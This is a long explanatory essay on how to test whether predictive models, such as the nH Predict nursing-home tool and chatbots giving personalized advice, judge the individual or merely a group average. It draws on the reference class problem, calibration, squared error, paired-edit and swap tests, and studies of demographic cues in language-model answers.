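# Checking whether a model judges the individual or the group average

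## What it means to say that a model judges the individual

A predictive model is a computer program that uses recorded facts about a case to estimate something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or how many days a patient will need in a nursing home. Developers build these models from the records of many past cases, but the firms that sell them and the insurers, hospitals and lenders that use them often present the result as a judgment about one person. Statisticians and philosophers still disagree about whether records of many people can ever yield a probability that belongs to one of them. Someone testing a particular product has the more practical problem of working out what "individual" means in the claims made about it and which observations would support those claims.

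In March 2023, Judith Sullivan, 76, was recovering from major surgery in a Connecticut nursing home when she learned that her insurer would stop paying for her stay on the grounds that she was well enough to go home. She could not walk more than a few feet, even with help. The KFF Health News article *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care for Medicare Advantage Patients* described nH Predict, the tool that had produced a report on her. It searches millions of medical records for patients with a similar diagnosis, age and other characteristics, and uses them to estimate what care the new patient will need and for how long. A spokesperson for naviHealth, the company behind the tool, denied that it makes coverage decisions and said its purpose was "personalized" discharge planning. But neither Sullivan's report nor her denial notice mentioned her inability to climb stairs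 or the surgical wound that needed a new dressing every day.

People who know the tool disagree about whether it looked at her own situation. MedCity News (2018) presented it as a way to craft a "personalized" care plan, drawing on 4 million patient records. The patients and families who later sued naviHealth's parent, UnitedHealth Group, allege in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that the tool produces "generic recommendations". They also list the facts that it compares with its database, which by then held six million patients: diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a forecast can use four facts about a woman and still miss the ones that decide whether she can live at home.

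### Three strengths of the claim

The weak claim is that the model's output depends on this person's own details. To test it, one changes a detail, leaves everything else alone, and watches whether the output moves. No patient has to recover or relapse for this, because the test needs no outcomes at all. nH Predict very probably passes. Medical Xpress (2023) described a sample report in which scores for mobility, activity and cognition lead to an anticipated length of stay in a skilled nursing facility, and it would be odd if a patient with a much better mobility score got the same number of days. Passing is cheap, though. A horoscope depends on the customer's date of birth. The weak claim also has to name its details, since a model can respond to age and ignore wounds. (That Sullivan's report omitted her wound does not prove that the model never received the information, but it is a good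 reason to check.)

The middle claim is that using those details makes the judgments more accurate than a group average would be. Testing it requires a set of people whose data the developer did not use to build the model and, for each person, the model's prediction, a simpler prediction, and the actual outcome. If the model's predictions are closer to the outcomes than the simpler ones are, by more than chance would explain, the middle claim holds for people like these.

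The best-known number about nH Predict, a "90% error rate", cannot settle the middle claim in either direction. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) traces it to the lawsuit, where the plaintiffs derive it from the share of challenged denials that were reversed. By the plaintiffs' own estimate, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, then, about 200 would be appealed and 180 reversed, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 were mistakes. The people who appeal may well have the strongest cases. A reversal also overturns the insurer's decision to stop paying, which doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. And the figure isn't compared with how a plain average for patients of the same age would have done.

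Outsiders cannot easily produce a better number. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires the insurer to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and what its makers designed it to do, but not the data, rules or source code. The magistrate judge also deferred the question of whether the tool makes coverage decisions at all. Elkins's *Scheduling Order* (2026) requires the case to be ready for trial by around December 6, 2027.

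The strong claim is that the number is correct for this particular person, not only on average over similar people. It presupposes that each person has an individual probability, a chance of the outcome in an event that happens once. The statistician Philip Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) separates "groupist" accounts, which treat a probability as a frequency in a collection of cases, from "individualist" accounts, which attach it to the single case. One of his examples is the actress Angelina Jolie, who wrote in 2013 that she carried a faulty gene and that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, adding that the risk differs from woman to woman. Dawid found the figure's apparent source on the website of a genetic testing company, which gave a risk of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. That figure is a frequency in a group, but Jolie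 presented it as her own risk.

It is hard to say what would count as evidence that 87% was right for Jolie. Whether or not she developed the disease, the outcome would be compatible with a risk of 87%, and also with a risk of 60%. She then had preventive surgery, which changed the event being forecast. Dawid concludes that individual risk remains highly problematic as a concept, but allows that people can use it in practice if they know the pitfalls.

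A model that reacts to details unrelated to the outcome can meet the weak claim but fail the middle one, and a model that meets the middle claim may still not meet the strong one. Because "personalized" covers all three, a seller can show that the output changes from patient to patient and let the buyer conclude that the number is the patient's own. The federal rules that have applied to Sullivan's kind of insurance since January 2024 are also ambiguous. They require decisions based on "the circumstances of the specific individual", and it is unclear from that phrase alone which of the three claims is meant.

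### The working terms

Each of the tests relies on a few terms from statistics, all of them simple.

A prediction is a number that a model gives before the outcome is known, such as a 70% chance that a particular patient will still need care after 14 days. nH Predict gives a number of days instead of a probability, but the same logic applies to testing it.

The outcome is what then happens. It is 1 if a therapist examines the patient on day 14 and finds that she still needs care, and 0 if the therapist finds that she does not. The outcome should be something the prediction cannot influence, such as the finding of a therapist who has not seen the prediction. The plaintiffs against UnitedHealth allege that managers set targets to keep nursing home stays within 1% of the days that nH Predict projected. If that is true, comparing projected days with actual days would make the tool look very accurate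 whatever the patients needed, because the projection would have helped determine how long they stayed.

A group average is the share of positive outcomes in a group. If 30 of 50 patients with a broken hip still need care after two weeks, the group average is 60%. Each patient belongs to many groups, and the difficulty of choosing among them is called the reference class problem.

A baseline is the simpler predictor that a model must beat. For rain in April, a baseline could forecast the same chance every day, equal to the share of April days on which it usually rains. If a weather service with a supercomputer cannot do better than that, the supercomputer adds nothing to the forecast.

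Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days to which she gives a 30% chance of rain.

Squared error, also called the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. Suppose the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. If it rains, the gap is 0.3 and its square is 0.09. If it stays dry, the gap is 0.7 and its square is 0.49. Her score is the average of these squares over many days, and lower is better. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It also means that a forecaster who knows the true frequency gets the best average score by stating it.

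### A thousand rehabilitation patients

An invented example can illustrate these terms, and unlike with nH Predict, every rate is known. A rehabilitation centre admits 1,000 patients, and the outcome is whether a patient still needs care after 14 days. Half of the patients are older, and 60% of them still need care, compared with 20% of the younger half. Half of each age group had a complication after surgery. Among older patients, 80% of those with a complication still need care, compared with 40% of those without one. Among younger patients, the rates are 30% and 10%. In total, 400 of the 1,000 patients still need care.

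Four models make predictions for these patients. The constant model gives everyone 40%. The age-group model gives older patients 60% and younger patients 20%. The detailed model uses age and complication, and gives each patient the true rate for that combination. The decoy model uses the same four numbers as the detailed model, but assigns them within each age group by birthday. Older patients get 80% if they were born on an odd day of the month and 40% if they were born on an even day, while younger patients get 30% or 10% respectively. Odd and even birthdays are equally common in this population and are unrelated to complications or recovery.

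| Patients (250 in each row) | Still need care | Constant | Age-group | Detailed | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, complication | 200 (80%) | 40% | 60% | 80% | 80% or 40% |
| Older, no complication | 100 (40%) | 40% | 60% | 40% | 80% or 40% |
| Younger, complication | 75 (30%) | 40% | 20% | 30% | 30% or 10% |
| Younger, no complication | 25 (10%) | 40% | 20% | 10% | 30% or 10% |
| Squared error, all patients | | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.225 |

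The age-group model gives each of the 500 older patients a 60% chance of still needing care. For the 300 who do, the gap between prediction and outcome is 0.4 and the squared gap is 0.16, which adds up to 48. For the 200 who do not, the gap is 0.6 and the squared gap is 0.36, which adds up to 72. The older patients therefore contribute 120. The model gives each younger patient a 20% chance. The 100 who still need care contribute 0.64 each and the 400 who do not contribute 0.04 each, which adds up to 80. The total for both groups is 200, and dividing by the 1,000 patients gives a score of 0.20.

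If a share *p* of a group has the outcome and the model predicts *f* for everyone in it, the group's average squared error is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The first term remains even when *f* equals *p*, which is why the detailed model scores 0.175 rather than zero. The second term is the error added by predicting the wrong rate. Among older patients, the rate is 60% whatever their birthday, so the decoy's prediction of 80% or 40% is off by 0.2, which adds 0.04. Among younger patients, its prediction is off by 0.1, which adds 0.01. Averaged over the two age groups, the decoy's error is 0.025 higher than the age-group model's.

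The detailed model improves on the age-group model by exactly the same 0.025. The same four numbers improve the forecasts when assigned by complication but worsen them when assigned by birthday. Someone who saw only the predictions could not tell the detailed model from the decoy. Both look equally personal and pass a test of the weak claim, since each model's output changes when the relevant detail changes.

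Checking calibration rules out the decoy, because of the 250 patients to whom the decoy gives 80%, only 150, or 60%, need care. But it doesn't distinguish the other three models, which are all calibrated overall. The constant model uses no information about the patient, but it gives everyone 40%, and 40% of all patients need care. The age-group model's 60% and 20% match the rates among the patients who receive them, and so do the detailed model's four numbers. A vendor who reports that a product is "well calibrated" has therefore ruled out only the decoy.

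The detailed model is also a table of group averages, but its groups have 250 patients instead of 500. It meets the middle claim relative to the age-group baseline because its error is lower. The table gives no evidence about whether 80% is right for each of the 250 older patients with a complication.

These dependencies suggest an order for the checks. A tester first settles which facts about a person count, because that determines which details to vary and which baseline the model must beat. The tester then checks whether the output changes with those details, which takes little work and can end the inquiry early, and then compares the model's errors with the baseline's. Language models meant to answer as a particular person need versions of both tests. Calibration within subgroups follows, because a model can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated for one group. The tester then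 reaches the strong claim, for which outcome data are no longer enough. Claims that a treatment will help one patient more than another need their own methods, because nobody can observe the same patient treated and untreated at the same time, though repeated trials on one patient can sometimes come close. Rules that demand an individual decision come last, because a tester can judge compliance only after working out which of the three claims the rule requires.

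## Choosing which facts about a person count

Before testing anything, a tester has to get the claimant to list the facts about the person that went into the judgment, because the same person can have several correct rates. In the rehabilitation example, an older patient who had no complication after surgery belongs to four groups. The share still needing care after 14 days is 40% among all patients at the centre, 60% among older patients, 25% among patients of any age without a complication (125 of 500), and 40% among older patients without a complication. All four rates are correct, so her chance of still needing care has no definite value until someone says which facts to count.

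The detailed model does not solve this, because its 40% is itself an average, for the 250 patients who share two facts with her. Suppose the centre also recorded who lives alone, and half of these 250 patients do. Suppose 55% of that half still need care, compared with 25% of the rest. The average is still 40%, so the model is as accurate for the group as before, but 40% is not the rate in either half. A fourth fact could split those halves in turn. Models too complicated to write out as a table have the same problem, because training one comes down to finding groups of similar people automatically, as Roth and Tolbert (2025) put it in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*.

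### Venn, Reichenbach and Hájek

In the nineteenth century, the English logician John Venn examined this problem using an imaginary man called John Smith. Smith has any number of properties, so he belongs to any number of classes, and nothing about him makes one of them the right one to use. Venn thought this fairly harmless when each class contains the next, as animals include men and men include Englishmen. Statistics for the wider classes are then just less informative, so it makes sense to use the narrowest class that still has enough cases.

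Choosing which facts count is harder when a person belongs to overlapping classes. Suppose that a stay in Madeira harms nine in ten English people and helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis, and that Smith is English and has tuberculosis. Both figures could be true whether nearly all English tuberculosis patients died there or nearly all recovered. Most people would judge by Smith's tuberculosis, but, as Venn pointed out, this relies on medical knowledge that is in neither figure.

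Venn also saw that an insurer need not worry much about this choice. It could price Smith as an Englishman or as a tuberculosis patient, and its books would balance over many customers either way, at least until customers worked out which description got them the lower premium. But Smith goes to Madeira only once, so he can't rely on results averaging out over many cases.

The usual advice, from the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem, is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For the rehabilitation patient, that is the 250 people who share both her recorded facts. The advice is good, but it gives no guidance when a person belongs to two narrow classes and there are no data on people who belong to both. Roth and Tolbert illustrate this with a puzzle from the philosopher Renée Bolinger. A thousand people attend a rodeo and only ten of them pay. Ten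 of the thousand are former boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former boy scout there. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if he counts as one of the crowd, 10% if he counts as a scout and 33% if he counts as a Canadian.

(As it happens, these particular counts give Alfred away. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so at least one payer must be both, and Alfred is the only person who is both. He paid. One more paying visitor would restore the puzzle.)

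The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the probability of an event can change with the way one classifies the event, both on the view that a probability is a frequency in a class and on the main rival views. These rivals include the classical view, which counts equally possible cases; the logical view, on which a probability measures how strongly the evidence supports a statement; the propensity view, on which it is a physical tendency; and the view that it is somebody's degree of belief.

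Treating a probability as a degree of belief doesn't settle which facts count, because a doctor who reports how confident she is still has to decide which facts should make her more or less confident. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that the real problem is working out which objective considerations ought to constrain a belief about one case. A radical subjectivist can refuse to name any. Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, reports that Hájek calls such positions "no-theory" theories because they don't specify enough about probabilities to guide anyone's beliefs or actions.

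### Dawid's two directions

Dawid examines reasoning both from groups to individuals and from individuals to groups. The first starts with frequencies and tries to draw a conclusion about one person. His example is the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. One picks a few characteristics, such as age, sex, smoking, drinking and exercise, finds the people in the records who match Sam on all of them, and takes their death rate. Dawid calls this rate an "individualized risk". He accepts that it is useful but doubts that it is Sam's "individual risk", because it depends on which characteristics one picked and may leave out things one knows about Sam.

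Whether someone can treat the group's rate as Sam's depends on how she thinks of probability. A strict frequentist, who defines probability as a frequency in repeated trials, needs Sam to be identical to the others in every relevant respect, which is impossible to satisfy. Someone who thinks of probability as personal belief needs only to know nothing that would lead her to distinguish Sam from the others in the group. Statisticians call such cases "exchangeable". For example, a lecturer who knows nothing about her students can reasonably use the overall failure rate as the chance that one of them, Karl, will fail. Once she learns that Karl is particularly bright, the overall rate is still true, but she can no longer reasonably use it as his chance of failing.

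Judith Sullivan's nurses were in the lecturer's second position. Even if the average stay for patients of her age and diagnosis was accurate, a nurse who changed her wound dressing every day had reason not to use it to predict Sullivan's stay.

Dawid finds no good reason to expect the rate to settle as more facts about a person are added, and little evidence that it does. If it did settle, one might call the final value the person's true risk, an idea Dawid discusses under the name "deep risk". Evidence would be hard to collect because fewer people match with each added fact, until only Sam is left. With enough facts about the thumb, the coin, the table and the air, even the chance of heads on a coin toss might become 0 or 1.

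Reasoning from individual to group runs the other way. A forecaster states a probability for every case, using a fixed body of information, and one then compares the forecasts with what happened. The test is severe. The average forecast has to match the actual rate in every subset of cases that one could pick out using that same information, for instance all the Tuesdays that followed two wet days. Dawid proved that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass, their forecasts must get closer and closer as the cases accumulate. So the information does, in the long run, fix the numbers, which reasoning from groups to individuals never managed to do. (It does not fix the number for any single person, for reasons that belong with the limits of outcome data.)

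Suppose a forecaster knows only which of nine categories a violence questionnaire puts each offender in. The only forecasts that can pass are the actual reoffending rates in the nine categories. Individual risk and individualized risk are then the same, but only because the forecaster knows nothing beyond the category. With more information, the correct forecasts change, and the new ones average out to the old ones, just as the 55% for patients who live alone and the 25% for those who don't average out to 40%. Dawid concludes that a risk is always relative to an information base, so a vendor who states a risk without the information behind it has stated it incompletely.

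### Is it a real problem?

Hubert uses physics to reply to Hájek. He thinks that probabilities are the long-run frequencies that the laws of nature would produce from almost any starting conditions, so a complete physical theory would determine how a given series of events would continue, leaving no free choice of class. This answers only what Hájek calls the metaphysical problem, whether there is a fact about which class is right, and leaves the epistemological problem of finding out which one it is. Hubert grants that extracting precise predictions from physics is mostly impossible for complex systems, such as a recovering hip patient, and that people may have to fall back on past observations.

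Roth and Tolbert defend the more practical position that the problem remains for any one person but shrinks for a model that makes predictions about many people. When two such models disagree widely, data can show that at least one of them is wrong.

Höltgen (2026) writes in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On his account, every probability is the output of a method. Someone decides which facts about a situation to keep, then applies a rule that turns them into a number. Even with casino dice, one keeps the symmetry of the die and ignores the name of the croupier. He concludes that there is no correct class to look for, and that one chooses the method whose predictions add up correctly over the cases one cares about.

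Höltgen shows why, for many purposes, forecasts only need to add up to the right totals. Suppose someone minds getting wet three times as much as carrying an umbrella on a dry day. She should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. If the forecasts add up to the right number of wet days, both over the days above 25% and over the days below it, they correctly predict her total discomfort, whichever days in each group turn out wet. Höltgen also says that Jolie was right to read 87% as her own risk, as long as she understood that people had constructed the number with a model rather than discovered it in her.

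This works very well for Venn's insurer. It works less well for Smith, who will not make enough trips to Madeira for the errors to cancel. For a few grave choices, such as a treatment for breast cancer, Höltgen thinks it is too big an assumption that the predictions will add up over so small a set, and he suggests more caution than in everyday, low-stakes decisions. His argument removes the need to find the one true class, but somebody still has to choose a class, and the insurer and the patient may want different ones. If a forecast adds up correctly over all hip patients but is too low for those with open wounds, the insurer's total is right, but the patients with wounds go home too early.

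His argument also means that the tester's list of facts is not enough to determine the number. Two mortality tables can sort people by the same facts and still give different rates because they come from different records, so the claimant has to name the records as well.

### How narrow the class can be

People in a narrower class resemble the person more, but there are fewer of them, and a rate from a few people is unreliable. The usual 95% margin of error for a rate *p* observed in *n* cases is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The range from one margin below the observed rate to one margin above it will contain the true rate in about 95 samples out of 100. For an observed rate of 50%, the margin is about 10 percentage points with 100 cases and 3 points with 1,000.

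| Similar cases | Margin of error | Range | Gap at which splitting the class starts to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 47% to 53% | 3 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | 40% to 60% | 10 points |
| 10 | ±31 points | 19% to 81% | 32 points |

With ten similar cases, five of whom still needed care, the data can barely distinguish a patient group that usually recovers from one that usually doesn't. (The formula is rough for so few cases, but better ones don't rescue the situation.)

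The last column comes from expected squared error. Estimating a rate from *n* cases, instead of knowing it, adds *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* to that error. Splitting the class into two equal halves leaves *n*/2 cases for each rate, which doubles this term, so the split adds another *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. But if the true rates in the halves differ by *d*, the common average is off by *d*/2 for each half, and the split removes the resulting squared error of *d*²/4. For rates near 50%, the split reduces the total error when *d* is larger than about 1/√*n*.

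In the rehabilitation example, the older patients with and without a complication differ by 40 points. With records of 500 older patients, a gap of about 4 points would be enough to justify the split. Splitting by birthday gains nothing at any sample size, because the true gap is zero, but the developer doesn't know that. With only ten older patients born on odd days and ten on even days, chance alone produces a gap of 20 points or more about half the time. A developer who keeps every split that looks large in a small sample will unintentionally build something like the decoy model.

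The margin of error is also easy to misread as a statement about the person. Dawid discusses critics of violence-prediction tools who made this mistake with a card game. A player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond, so he should win 75% of the time. The critics gave a range of 72% to 78% for his success rate over 1,000 deals, and 66% to 82% over 100 deals. They applied the same formula to a single deal and got 12% to 99%, which they offered as the margin of error for an individual. But his success rate on one deal is either 100% or 0%, so no interval in between describes it. The 75% already accounts for the uncertainty about the outcome.

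The same confusion can make a product look better than it is. If a vendor reports a patient's risk as "60%, plus or minus 3 points", the 3-point margin reflects a sample of around a thousand similar cases. The patient may still be far from the average of those cases. In the rehabilitation example, the 60% rate for older patients combines groups at 80% and 40%.

Since more detailed information makes forecasts harder to validate, Dawid suggests that it may be worth deliberately using less. A forecaster deciding on parole could use only a few simple characteristics, which would make her forecasts less sharp but give her a better chance of validating them. A statute could even specify the characteristics. The drawback is that a prisoner might appeal because the list omits something important about him, and Dawid would leave it to the prisoner to make that case.

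### What treating someone as an individual requires

Philosophers of discrimination also treat this as a moral question, because "you didn't treat me as an individual" is a complaint about respect as well as accuracy. In *We Are All Different* (2011), Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues, roughly, that we treat a person as an individual when we use all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistical information. On this view, using a group rate is not wrong in itself, but relying on it alone is wrong when more such information is available.

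The historian John Hope Franklin, who was black, belonged to the Cosmos Club in Washington. Roth and Tolbert retell his story of a white woman at the club who handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were black and few of the members were, so his race was some evidence that he was an attendant. But every attendant wore a uniform and Franklin did not. By Lippert-Rasmussen's standard, she failed to treat him as an individual because she didn't use the better evidence in front of her.

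Using all the available information may not be enough. If all anyone knows about a man at the rodeo is that he was in a crowd where 990 out of 1,000 people sneaked in, the available information supports a 99% probability that he sneaked in too. A court that fined him on that basis would also have to fine the ten people who paid. The standard is easy to meet when little is known about a person, so much depends on what "reasonably" means and how hard an insurer or a court has to look for more information.

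Benjamin Eidelson argues in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) that treating people as individuals means giving reasonable weight to available, relevant evidence of how they have used their autonomy to shape their lives, and not judging their choices in a way that belittles their capacity to choose. Under this account, a patient who has practised on the stairs every day and arranged for her sister to move in has a complaint if a forecast of how she will manage at home uses only her age and diagnosis. Adding her blood tests to the model would not answer that complaint, even if it made the forecast more accurate.

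Lippert-Rasmussen's standard is easier to test than Eidelson's. A tester can compare the facts in a patient's file with those the model received, and check whether any of the missing ones predict the outcome. Eidelson's standard requires someone to judge which facts reflect a person's choices, which can't be done with an accuracy score. I think a product could meet both standards and still give only the rate for a well-chosen group.

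### The form of a checkable claim

When a probability is given without a reference class, people supply their own, often wrongly. Dawid describes a survey of pedestrians in five cities about what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. Forecasters mean that it rains the next day in three out of ten cases when the weather conditions are like today's. Some pedestrians in New York and Berlin thought it meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain, and a woman in Amsterdam thought the number indicated how much rain would fall.

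Software can leave just as much unspecified. Dawid gives a typical statement from a program that assesses psychiatric patients. It puts the chance that the patient will commit a violent act towards someone in the next several months between 20% and 32%, with a best estimate of 26%. The statement includes no facts about the patient, no group to which the 26% applies, and no date by which one could say whether the forecast had come true.

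A checkable claim names the features, the population, the outcome and the time span. With an invented age limit and dates, the detailed model's claim about one kind of patient would read: "Of the patients this centre admitted in 2024 and 2025 who were 75 or over and had a complication after surgery, 80% still needed care on day 14, in the judgment of a therapist who had not seen the forecast."

The features should be the facts the model received, which may be fewer than the facts in the file. The population is the group whose records produced the rate, which determines where one would expect the rate to hold. A rate from one rehabilitation centre may be wrong for another that admits sicker patients, even if the model uses the same features in both. The outcome has to be what matters for the decision. nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay, but Sullivan's dispute was about whether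 she could manage at home. The time span covers the period the records come from and the deadline for the outcome, because a forecast without a deadline can never turn out to be wrong.

Jolie's 87% shows how these parts get lost. Her article left out the "up to" and "by age 70" from the testing company's figure. Neither she nor the company said which women the figure came from, so a tester doesn't know which group to count cases in.

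## Testing whether the output changes with the person's details

Once a claimant has listed the facts that went into a judgment, a tester can change those facts and see whether the model's judgment changes. This tests the weak claim and doesn't require knowing any outcomes.

In a paired edit, a tester makes two copies of one patient's file that differ only in whether they record a complication. If the model's forecasts differ, the complication is the reason. Comparing different patients can't show this, because those who had a complication may also differ in age, diagnosis and much else, and any of these could explain a higher forecast. The test requires permission to run the model but not access to its source code, which the court in the UnitedHealth case did not order the insurer to hand over. Running nH Predict on Judith Sullivan's file with and without her open wound would show whether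 the wound affected her forecast. If the tool has no field for a wound, it could not have taken hers into account.

### The edits, in order

The tester first runs the model with no personal details to get a baseline to compare later outputs with. If a chatbot recommends the same exercise plan with no details as with a full set, the tester can stop there.

The tester then changes one detail at a time in a complete file, restoring each before changing the next. A detail can be either deleted or replaced. Freedman and Toni (2026) used both methods in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, an experiment on how models choose between two options. They either deleted a detail or set it to the same middling value for both options. Deleting a detail can itself give the model information, because a missing mobility score may suggest a patient too ill for the assessment. Replacing one can create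 an implausible person, such as a 45-year-old with great-grandchildren. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) replaced details in questions about social stereotypes but only removed them in medical questions, because it is hard to say how a small change in a heart measurement should affect the answer.

Overlapping details can also mislead a tester. If a file lists both diabetes and insulin, deleting either one may not change the output, because the other still indicates diabetes. A tester who edits them separately could wrongly conclude that the model ignores diabetes, so they have to be edited together.

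In the swap test, the tester picks two people from the same group and exchanges everything in their files except the facts that define the group. Suppose one older rehabilitation patient had a complication and another did not. The age-group model gives both of them 60% before and after the swap. The detailed model gives one 80% and the other 40%, and the swap reverses these forecasts. Half of random pairs of older patients differ in whether they had a complication, and swapping their details changes each forecast by 40 points. Half of random pairs of younger patients also differ, and swapping their details changes each forecast by 20 points. The detailed model's average change over all patients is therefore 15 points.

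The tester also adds a rare fact that decides the case. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that gives a certain Professor X a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor reports that he has just fractured his hip. (Later retellings gave him a broken leg, and the example is now known by that name.) Such facts are too rare for a formula to have learned a weight for them, but anyone who hears one stops trusting the formula. At the rehabilitation centre, the tester could add that the patient had a severe stroke on day 3. All four models would ignore this because none of them has an input for it. A model that reads free text could change its output.

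A changed forecast alone proves little, because such models also react to added details that should not matter. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a cue naming a wrong answer made three small language models give that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. So the tester should also add an equally unusual fact that has no bearing on recovery, such as the patient losing her reading glasses on day 3. The model passes if the stroke changes the forecast a great deal and the lost glasses hardly change it.

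Finally, the tester changes details together, because a model may respond to each of two facts alone but ignore one when given both.

Here is what the simpler edits do to the four models, in percentage points.

| Edit | Constant | Age-group | Detailed | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older becomes younger | 0 | 40 | 50 or 30 | 50 or 30 |
| Complication removed | 0 | 0 | 40 or 20 | 0 |
| Odd birthday becomes even | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 or 20 |
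| Swap within an age group (average) | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The decoy passes the swap test, which gives it the same 15 points as the detailed model, because its forecast depends on the patient's birthday as strongly as the detailed model's depends on the complication. A tester who thinks of editing the birthday will catch it, but only because she already knows that birthdays don't affect recovery. If the decoy used the day of admission instead, she might be less sure, since a patient who arrives on a Friday may not see a physiotherapist until Monday. Editing the day would show that it affects the forecast, but not whether it affects recovery. The edits can therefore identify a model that ignores the details, but not one that uses them badly. To find that out, she needs to score the same swap against outcomes, which tests the middle claim.

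### Telling a real change from a random one

Each of the four rehabilitation models always gives the same number for the same file. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, usually choose their words partly at random, so their answers to the same file can vary. The tester has to run each version of the file many times and compare how often each answer comes up.

Matton and colleagues did this with a question about two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, each with a sentence about their strengths. Over 100 runs, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 preferred the woman 74% of the time. The researchers then swapped only the genders, and the model preferred the 26-year-old, now a man, just 30% of the time. With 100 runs of each version, chance could explain a gap of about 12 points, so the 44-point gap is a real change.

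When the model gives a particular answer about half the time, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two versions is about 1.96 × √(0.5/*n*), where *n* is the number of runs of each version. The margin is 44 percentage points with 10 runs, 20 with 50 and about 4 with 1,000. A tester who tries each version once or twice can easily report an effect that doesn't exist.

Switching off the randomness does not help much, because the model then always gives its most likely answer. An edit that raises the probability of "yes" from 55% to 95% leaves the answer unchanged, while one that raises it from 49% to 51% changes the answer from "no" to "yes". Where the software shows the probabilities, the tester should read them directly.

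The order and wording of a question can also change the answer. Freedman and Toni wrote each of their problems in four versions, which differed only in the order of the attributes and options, and ran each version three times. Any two of the twelve answers to the same problem agreed about 73% of the time. In that set-up, an edit that reverses a quarter of the choices is not evidence of an effect, because the choices reverse that often anyway. A tester should therefore try several wordings and count an effect only if it is clearly larger than the differences between them.

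Testing more edits produces more false alarms. Someone who tries 40 edits and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time should expect about two. Repeating the promising edits on fresh runs removes most of these false alarms.

### Cues to a person's group

A model can respond to a person's details because they reveal which group the person belongs to. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested this with 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and chatbots. To the end of each conversation, the researchers added a first-person question, such as whether a symptom called for a doctor, whether the user qualified for a government benefit, or what starting salary to ask for. The answers should not have depended on who was asking. A doctor had checked that this was true for the symptoms, and the salary questions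 already gave the job, location, education and experience.

Changing the user's details changed the answers of both models tested, Llama 3 and Qwen 3. Llama 3 answered Black and White users differently on a little under half of the medical questions, and in some of the five subject areas the models answered certain groups differently on more than half of the questions. Older users were less likely than younger ones to be told to see a doctor for the same symptoms, and they got lower salary recommendations for the same qualifications.

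Those shares count every question with a statistically detectable difference, and with thousands of conversations per question, even very small differences are detectable. For the medical and legal topics, the researchers also chose the questions on which each model was least certain, where answers change most easily. The largest average gap in salary between groups was just over $400.

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) largely repeated the experiment with three other models and measured the size of the differences. Even where the differences were significant, the salary gap between the groups furthest apart averaged about $360. On the yes-or-no questions, the groups furthest apart got different answers to at most 2.5 questions out of 50. The individual conversation that came before the question mattered far more, changing the recommended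 salary for the same job by up to $20,000.

The topics of users' conversations predicted the advice better than users' personal characteristics did. A user who had discussed a job search could get a different salary recommendation from one who had discussed travel. Neplenbroek and colleagues also asked Kimi K2.6, a larger model, to guess users' characteristics from their conversations. It did better than always guessing the most common answer for only two characteristics, gender and English proficiency, so it is doubtful that the models were inferring each user's group and answering accordingly. The topics partly reflected users' groups, because different groups talk about different things.

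A model can pass this test by responding to irrelevant details about a person. The models responded strongly to the user's own earlier conversation, so a seller could truthfully say that the advice varied from user to user. But the salary question already contained every fact that should affect the answer, so an earlier chat about travel is as irrelevant as a birthday in the decoy model.

Even when a test directly targets group membership, its result depends on how the tester signals the group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) ran 14.8 million prompts asking for healthcare, salary and legal advice. They signalled that a user was Black or White through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement. For each question, they measured how far each cue shifted the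 answer compared with no cue, then checked whether different cues for the same group shifted the same answers in the same direction.

Different kinds of cues for the same group often had different effects. Two lists of names with few names in common had almost identical effects, with a correlation of about 0.99. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) But names and explicit statements correlated at about 0.84, and dialect correlated with the other cues at only about 0.49. In legal advice, GPT-5.2 appeared to favour Black users with some cues and disfavour them with others.

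Black and White versions of the same cue changed the answers in nearly the same way, with a correlation of about 0.98, compared with 0.66 for different kinds of cue for the same group. The most likely reason is that adding a name, or a page of old conversation, changes the answer whichever group it points to. A tester who compares "no name" with "Tyrone" and finds a change may be measuring the effect of having any name at all. So besides the run with no details, the test needs a version with neutral details in the same format. The test also needs several kinds of cue before anyone can say whether a model responds to a group.

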